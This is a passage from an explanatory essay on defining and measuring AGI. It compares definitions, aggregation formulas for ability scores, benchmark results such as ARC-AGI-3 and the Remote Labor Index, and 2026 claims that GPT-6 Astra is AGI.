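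OpenAI's charter makes autonomy an explicit condition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, because people may choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. Even with separate ratings, a judge still has to know how much human help a system may receive during a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that performance-based definitions usually don't settle whether to count results that people have to coax out of a system.

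Few definitions mention cost, but one of Todd's proposed milestones is AI that does most economically important remote work for no more than a skilled human would charge. Suppose a system can do a job today but costs 64 times as much as a worker. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If it fell exactly fourfold a year, the system would match the worker's cost after three years, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore date the arrival of AGI three years apart if only one of them includes cost in the definition.

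Finally, anyone defining AGI has to decide whether it must be a single model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because its parts may be hard to separate and nobody uses the model alone. They admit the awkward result that the same model becomes more intelligent when someone improves its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Todd argues that building the right harness is a large part of the problem, and that AGI does not exist until somebody has built it. This is a reply to people who think current models lack only the right harness.

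Taken further, this approach could count a thousand specialised programs behind one menu as AGI, provided they covered enough tasks. The simplest way to exclude such a bundle is to require the system to learn new skills, because the bundle would fail at any task its programs weren't built for.

### Six definitions side by side

Legg now uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for one that can also match the achievements of exceptional people. The table compares Minimal AGI with five other definitions. Its entry for DeepMind is the "Competent" level, which Morris and colleagues consider closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

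| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks, and how many | Learning | Autonomy | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain in general | Almost any phase of industrial or military operations | Must acquire general knowledge | Implied, since it replaces people | A system that passes exams but could not run a factory |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Humans, not specified further | Most economically valuable work | Not mentioned | High | A system that only equals human workers, or needs close supervision |
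| DeepMind's "Competent AGI", 2023 | The median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Required | Rated separately | A system with wide range but mostly unskilled performance |
| ARC Prize | None named | New tasks of many kinds | The central condition | Not mentioned | A system with many skills that is slow to learn others |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult | Ten broad cognitive abilities, all of them | Must store new information long-term | Not mentioned | A system with a serious gap in any one ability, such as memory |
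| Legg's Minimal AGI | A typical person | The cognitive tasks people can typically do | Implied, since people typically learn | Implied by "agent" | A brilliant system that fails at something ordinary people manage |

None of the six sets a limit on cost or explains whether several programs working together count as one system.

The definitions can't simply be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. A system could outperform most workers at their jobs and still fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test because it couldn't remember last week's conversation. A system that passed their test could lack the professional knowledge needed to meet OpenAI's definition. A single ordinary weakness can keep a machine from counting as minimal AGI, even though that definition compares it only with a typical person.

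Some people define AGI by its economic effects, which the table leaves out. METR's overview mentions 10 percent growth in world GDP and a profit figure used by Microsoft and OpenAI. Morris and colleagues object to requiring such effects because a law or public opposition could stop people from using a system that was able to do the work. OpenAI's charter requires systems to "outperform humans", which avoids part of this problem if it means they only have to be able to do the work better, but the wording doesn't make that clear. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less emphasis on a future AGI than the charter did.

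### Generality and performance are separate

AI systems differ in range, meaning how many kinds of task they can attempt, and in skill, meaning how well they do them. A pocket calculator does only arithmetic, but at a superhuman level, while the first large language models could attempt almost any task people put into words, but usually did it badly. Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence combines range and skill into one number, so it can't show which of the two a system lacks. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, separate them in a grid. The examples of general systems below reflect their assessment in September 2023.

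| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
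| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

The calculator is at level 0 because Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI, however well it calculates.

"Levels of AGI" assigns a general system the highest level that it reaches on most tasks. Suppose a system reaches at least the Emerging level on 95 of 100 tasks, at least the Competent level on 60, and the Exceptional level on 5. The system is a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if "most" means at least 90 percent. So although generality and performance are different properties, counting the tasks a system can do requires first deciding how well it must do them.

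The DeepMind grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as a yes-or-no property. The criticism is fair, since a system that can do every kind of office work but nothing else fits neither column well. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality for agents instead. Goertzel had made a related point about the name AGI, that no real system will be completely general, though some can be more general than others.

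Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google executive, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because generality is the essential property and the models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial but reply that a model that is unreliable at coding and mathematics is not yet good enough. Both sides accepted that the models had wide range and made many mistakes, but they disagreed about whether a definition of AGI should set a minimum level of performance.

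### Whether the human level is a good place to draw the line

Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He and other early advocates of AGI expected machines to pass it, since they saw no reason for people to be the most intelligent things possible. Gubrud also expected AI to develop in unfamiliar ways and bypass human equivalence. He thought a machine that merely reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability, because it wouldn't tire and its copies wouldn't each need twenty years of education.

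The point is stronger for actual systems because their abilities are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that reaches the median human level on most tasks to be far above it on many of them. There may never be a machine that is human-level in the way a person is, with roughly human ability at everything.

There are still good reasons to compare machines with people. Humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, and psychologists have spent more than a century working out how to test them. A percentile is also easier to interpret than a score on an abstract scale. Knowing that a program diagnoses illnesses better than 90 percent of doctors helps someone decide whether to consult it.

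Todd gives an economic reason why the human level matters. An AI that can do only part of what people do remains a tool that makes workers more productive, as earlier technologies did, while one that could do almost everything would be more like an addition to the workforce. If it could also do AI research, it might speed up its own development. On this view, the human level matters because the economy consists of jobs that people do, even if that level isn't a special point on a scale of intelligence.

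This is a strong argument for comparing AI with people one job at a time, but a weaker one for a single threshold called AGI. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it could do most other jobs. The change he considers most important would then begin before the system met any definition in the table that requires competence at most tasks. He recommends naming such abilities directly where possible, and using "AGI" only after checking what the other person means by it.

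### How wording changes forecasts

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project, shows how much the choice of words can matter. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date for an even chance of this was 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their median date was 2116.

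The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents were also told to consider what would be feasible, not how quickly employers would adopt it. Perhaps "task" brings to mind something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests years of varied work and dealing with colleagues. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the two answers.

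Both dates are now mainly of historical interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. Professional-quality forecasters without a background in AI did worse, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts from late 2026 still differ partly because forecasters define AGI differently. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. Legg gives a 65 percent chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh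 Patel published in November 2026 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Legg and Erdil could both be right if a machine can do the cognitive tasks of a typical person in 2027 but robots that can replace plumbers and nurses take another thirteen years.

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This standard is far higher than Legg's, yet the top of the range equals his figure for the same date. Erdil gave only about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil and the AI Futures Project used nearly the same standard, and his forecast covered an extra year, so most of the difference must come from what they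 expect to happen, especially how much AI will speed up its own development.

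## Combining many abilities into one score

Forecasts of AGI would be easier to compare if everyone measured progress on the same scale. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a percentage score for how fully an AI matches the abilities of a well-educated adult. A score of 100 percent means AGI.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers developed it over many decades with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who remember long strings of digits also tend to remember long lists of words, both tests probably draw on a common ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow ones, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom and broad ones, such as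 reasoning and memory, in the middle. General intelligence is at the top, because people who are good at one broad ability tend to be good at the others. Almost all the major intelligence tests now follow the theory in some form.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 percent of the total to reward breadth. The table shows one sample task for each ability and the points two OpenAI models earned.

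| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the length of a warranty in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each attempt | 0 | 7 |
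| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the rotated copy of a shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
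| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The framework describes kinds of tasks but does not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can write suitable questions and grade a model's answers, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to reword questions in case a developer has trained a model on similar ones. A score of 100 requires mastery of everything on the list, which a college degree does not guarantee, so many graduates would probably score lower.

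GPT-5's total was first announced as 58 percent. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes the improvement over GPT-4 mainly to mathematics and to handling images, sound and much longer texts. Neither model earned a point for long-term memory storage. Developers stop adjusting a network once they finish training it, so it retains nothing from its users between sessions.

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no 2026 model has an official score. The research group Epoch AI rates newer models on its own index, with GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at about 162. But no point on that index represents human-level ability, so nobody can convert these ratings into a percentage of AGI.

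In 2025, Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A system with no long-term storage could score at most 90 percent, so it could not reach that threshold.

### The arithmetic mean and its alternatives

The total is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained in mathematics exactly offsets a point lost in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this can mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent without any long-term storage would have a form of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

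Another remedy is to change the average. The arithmetic mean belongs to a family called generalized means:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ xᵢ^p)^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score.

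For a system with scores of 80 and 20 percent, the arithmetic mean is 50, the geometric mean is 40, the harmonic mean is 32 and the lowest score is 20. If both scores were 50 percent, all four would be 50. Lowering p therefore penalises uneven scores.

Suppose a system scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 900 ÷ 10 = 90 percent. Its geometric mean is 0, because the scores are multiplied together and one of them is 0. The power mean with p = 0.5, halfway between the geometric mean (p = 0) and the arithmetic mean (p = 1), is 81 percent.

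The arithmetic mean suits abilities that people can use separately, such as speaking French and playing chess, while the geometric mean suits parts that are useless without one another, such as a car's engine and wheels. Long-term memory falls somewhere between these cases. GPT-5 could answer a chemistry question without remembering the previous day, but it could not have learned a job over several months as a new employee does.

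### Averaging over every value of p

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate competence in every essential ability. One reason is that human abilities depend on one another. For example, a poor working memory can hold back a person's reasoning. Instead of choosing a single p, Fourati calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results:

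AGI_AUC = ½ ∫ M_p dp, with p running from −1 to 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". The table shows Fourati's results for the two models next to the system with one missing ability. The GPT-5 result is based on the 58 percent version of its scores.

| Average | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 81% | 16% | 50% |
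| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AGI_AUC | about 36% | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, since it scores zero for storage. It is 16 percent because Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole mean 0. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, and using a thousandth instead would have given about 31 percent. The final figure is less sensitive, and with a true zero it would be about 22 percent instead of 24.

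The range of p has a larger effect. Averaging over p from 0 to 1, instead of from −1 to 1, would give GPT-5 about 45 percent. Fourati chose −1 to 1 as a compromise between averages that hide serious weaknesses and averages that give every uneven system a score near zero. That aim is sensible, but nothing known about intelligence supports choosing those two limits over others.

The measure rewards developers for working on the weakest ability. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent for storage and the same as GPT-5 on everything else. Its arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55 percent.

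Fourati also argues that the lower totals agree better with hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6 percent on a test called BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because a score depends on how hard the test's makers chose to make it, so someone could find a test to match almost any total. In Fourati's own data, GPT-5.1, a slightly later model than GPT-5 Pro, scored 88 percent on a set of advanced science questions and 1 percent on a set of mathematics contest problems.

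When Fourati applies the same formula to 17 existing benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, scores 67 percent, not far below its arithmetic mean of 72. Its lowest score is 23 percent, and none of the benchmarks tests whether a model remembers earlier sessions, so the choice of tests can evidently matter more than the choice of average. Fourati accepts that a total is little evidence of progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

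Strict averages also give odd results for people. A blind person would score close to zero on visual processing, which would greatly lower the geometric mean, although blindness does not deprive anyone of general intelligence. Defending the score by saying that blind people manage through hearing, touch and memory would concede that some abilities can make up for others, which strict averages are meant to rule out. Burnell and colleagues more plausibly suggest that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, though each one probably helps.

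GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so its combined score is at least as high for every p and every set of weights. But Khoja and Hiscott's claim that GPT-5 was roughly halfway to AGI depends on the choice of p and weights.

### Human tests given to machines

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly count the people in a photograph. A language model may do the calculus but miscount the people, so a good result on one test is much weaker evidence of what else it can do.

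A test can also measure a different ability in a machine than in a person. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes, to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when given the problems as pictures. When testers described the same problems in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. In another experiment, an engineer enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models' results fell sharply. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the models had more trouble seeing the puzzles than reasoning about them.

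The CHC score may count one weakness several times. GPT-5 lost 2 points for discovering rules, 3 for visual working memory and 6 for visual processing. These 11 points are about a quarter of the 43 it was missing, and poor vision could explain most of them.

Speed raises a similar problem. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people but got only 3 out of 10 points for speed, because it was slow with images, sounds and a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues note that a system's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection, so a company could raise the speed score by buying faster machines.

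Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that most of their tasks matter in their own right. An educated adult can solve a puzzle presented as a picture, and a system that can't do so lacks an ability that the adult has, whether the fault lies in its vision or its reasoning. They also acknowledge that the ten abilities overlap and that many tests need several at once. This reply is a good defence of the score as a checklist of things people can do, but it doesn't show that 57 percent is an amount of general intelligence, because the evidence that these tests measure a common ability comes from testing people.

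### Equal weights

Legg and Hutter weighted their environments by simplicity, but no comparable principle supports giving ten abilities equal weight. The result also depends on how the abilities are divided. The CHC score counts working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval separately. If the three counted as one ability, scored at their average, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65 percent.

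The same problem appears inside each ability. Of the ten points for auditory processing, four are for transcribing speech and three for the quality of the system's own voice. Rhythm, musical judgement and hearing the separate sounds in words get one point each. GPT-5 did well on speech and voice and failed the other three, so it scored 60 percent. Fourati calculates that equal weights for the five skills would have given it 33 percent.

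Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. Equal weights have the practical advantage that a company cannot adjust them afterwards to favour its own model. They are a defensible convention, which is enough for tracking the same kind of system from year to year. But they are a poor basis for saying how much of AGI remains to be built, since equally reasonable weights give different answers.

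### Tools that stand in for an ability

People who work with language models have found ways around some of these weaknesses. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the model's input so that the model doesn't need to remember it. A model that tends to invent facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. Long inputs require a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and don't scale to work that builds up over weeks. A search engine can find public facts but is a poor substitute for the experience an employee gains by working with the same colleagues.

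Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, but they admit that tools can change what a test measures. If a system looks up the answers to questions about historical events, the result measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They say that people who take the same test should at least have the same tools.

The software surrounding a model can greatly affect its score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 2026) reports two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out what its goals are. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

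The case against counting tools is weakest for memory. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks, a system must recall an address from earlier in the day or apply a format that a user explained that week. These tasks don't require the information to be inside the network, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a future memory could be a separate module. If a system passed the tests by using good notes, denying it the points because the notes were in a file would be arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues' stronger argument is that current workarounds break down over long periods, which testers can check by making the tests last for weeks.

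### DeepMind's profile of ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid an overall score. Their March 2026 framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

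DeepMind's framework gives much less separate credit for schoolwork than the CHC score, in which general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. The framework treats knowledge as part of memory and reading as part of perception, and it has no separate faculty for mathematics. Speed isn't a faculty either, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it alongside every faculty because a self-driving car, for example, must identify a hazard both correctly and in time.

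They would give a system private tasks that it could not have seen in training, and give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperformed. The resulting profile would show the system's strengths and weaknesses without requiring anyone to judge how much a strength in one faculty makes up for a weakness in another.

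However, the problem of averaging also arises within each faculty, because testers still have to combine many reasoning tasks into one score for reasoning. Burnell and colleagues mention simple aggregation and a more elaborate statistical model as options, but leave the choice open. They also want testers to report the uncertainty in each score, since a model may give very different answers when it repeats a task.

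So far the framework has been used only to illustrate the profiles of imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing tests inadequate, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a public contest to build better tests.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample, but far fewer than half of those people would pass the same test. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share would be higher, but most people are below the median in at least one faculty. A machine could therefore be as capable as a typical person, with a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and still fail the test.

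## Whether current models meet the definitions

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

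Neither man named a test that Astra had passed, as AGI Society pointed out that week. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while Huang offered no definition. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that OpenAI's phrase doesn't specify which humans, what the systems must be smarter at, or which tools they may use.

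Brockman was also vague about the date. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next model might be the one to cross most people's threshold. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

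Huang was blunter. He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* He cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw at the time, according to TechSpot. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus's reply, which accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Huang's financial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make his claim false.

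Astra counts as AI. It completes tasks that users set, so it acts toward goals in the ordinary sense, and the legal definitions cover it. Whether it is AGI depends on the definition used.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The result that attracted most attention at the launch came from ARC-AGI-3, a test based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this ratio over many tasks:

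difficulty of generalising to the task ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems master the same game and start with the same prior knowledge, which counts as 10 units. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 190. The denominator is prior knowledge plus experience, which comes to 20 for the first system and 200 for the second, so the first scores ten times as high on this task, although both play equally well.

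ARC Prize applies this idea to AGI. In its view, a system is AGI if it can learn every skill people can learn and needs no more experience than they do.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 hand-designed, turn-based games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions and noticing what changes. Each game has several levels, and later levels may require a rule that the player could ignore earlier. The designers avoided cultural knowledge, so having read about other games should help little. It is a small, practical test similar to Legg and Hutter's theoretical one, in which an agent also has to discover its goal by acting.

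To set a human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Counting actions is a way to measure experience, since every action teaches the player something about the game. Leaving out everyone who failed the level makes the baseline more demanding. ARC Prize also states that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two people without special training solved each one. This does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

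In spring 2026, the leading models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers examined 160 recordings of the two models' play to find out why.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. Opus learned that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it did not combine them to reproduce the target picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves testing that theory. Completing a level could also reinforce a wrong assumption. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the wrong assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level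 required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

Scores then rose quickly. The table combines results from several ARC Prize tests.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Using OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

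ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote notes in its own compact shorthand, recording each object's position and the exact order of its next moves. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, but the results proved this wrong.

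### The model or the whole system

Astra's two scores came from the same trained network. In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Changing the harness made more difference than increasing the reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 percent in the standard harness at maximum effort.

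OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, put the 99.9 percent beside Sol's score from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's earlier coverage made the same mistake, and explains that the fair comparison between the two models is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent. That is still an eightfold increase. Other developers' models can also gain from a better harness. Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to completing every level.

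ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. But the higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers the reasoning behind the last move without having to write it down. OpenAI says the settings it changed do not specifically target the test, and any developer can use them. The comparison would be less fair if the software contained hints about the games or gave the model tools that the human players lacked. ARC Prize also tried a third harness that let Astra run programs, and Astra wrote one to solve mazes and another to predict where guards would go. ARC Prize treats those results as a measure of the model and its tools combined.

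It therefore makes sense to judge the whole system, as long as testers specify which system they tested. A customer who uses Astra with different software is using a different system from the one that scored 99.9 percent.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's success. Its reason is that the test is narrow. ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn *any* skill a human can, and the games sample only a few. They have fixed rules and definite endings, while much of what people learn to do has neither. A new employee has to cope with colleagues who change their minds, and a scientist has to work out which questions are worth asking. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher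 at the University of New South Wales, similarly told Information Age that the test measures reasoning about new problems and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of intelligence.

Measuring efficiency by counting actions also leaves out cost. Human players received $115 for a 90-minute session in which they attempted about nine games, or roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's best run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if the run had covered all 135 games. These costs are not strictly comparable, because most of the human fee pays people for their time, but they matter to anyone who would include price in a definition of AGI.

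Astra had also learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game. Joscha Bach's complaint that current systems read far more than people do therefore concerns the denominator in Chollet's ratio. ARC Prize tries to avoid this problem by using games unlike anything in the training data, so that earlier reading gives little direct help. This reasonably tests how well a system handles novelty. It cannot show that the system became intelligent as efficiently as a child does, but most people who ask whether a machine is AGI want to know what it can do now.

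### Doing freelance work

Current models look less capable when tested on paid work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for clients on online platforms. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

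An AI agent receives the client's brief and any accompanying files, such as photographs or a voice recording, and has to produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of a professional standard. Judges using the overall comparison agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

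The best agent in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or 6 of the 240 projects. The next year, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects. In Anthropic's comparison, GPT-6 Astra, the model Huang called AGI, scored about 21 percent.

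Better software explains part of the rise. For Fable 5, the testers provided a computer with more than 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. As with the games, the score measures the whole system, not just the model.

The failures can be hard to spot. One brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its three-dimensional model was crude and misshapen, which someone would notice only by opening it. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which ranked the AI models in nearly the right order but passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3 percent. A company that relied on AI to check AI's work could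 greatly overestimate how much of it a client would accept.

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fable 5.2 falls short even on this selection of projects, where a tie counts as a success. The selection leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to the client, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. It covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, so 41.3 percent is not an estimate of the share of remote work AI could do, let alone the share of all economically valuable work.

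In another respect, passing the test requires more than human-level ability. Each project came from a specialist, and no single freelancer could do all 240. A jewellery designer would probably fail at animation, architecture and audio production, and a typical adult would surely score far below 41.3 percent. The results therefore favour the machine if AGI means matching one person, but it still falls well short if AGI means replacing the workforce.

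Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and a success rate of 15.8 percent, so a client who always spent the full budget would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would bring this down to about $363, not counting the cost of paying someone to find the failures.

### Skilled adults as the standard

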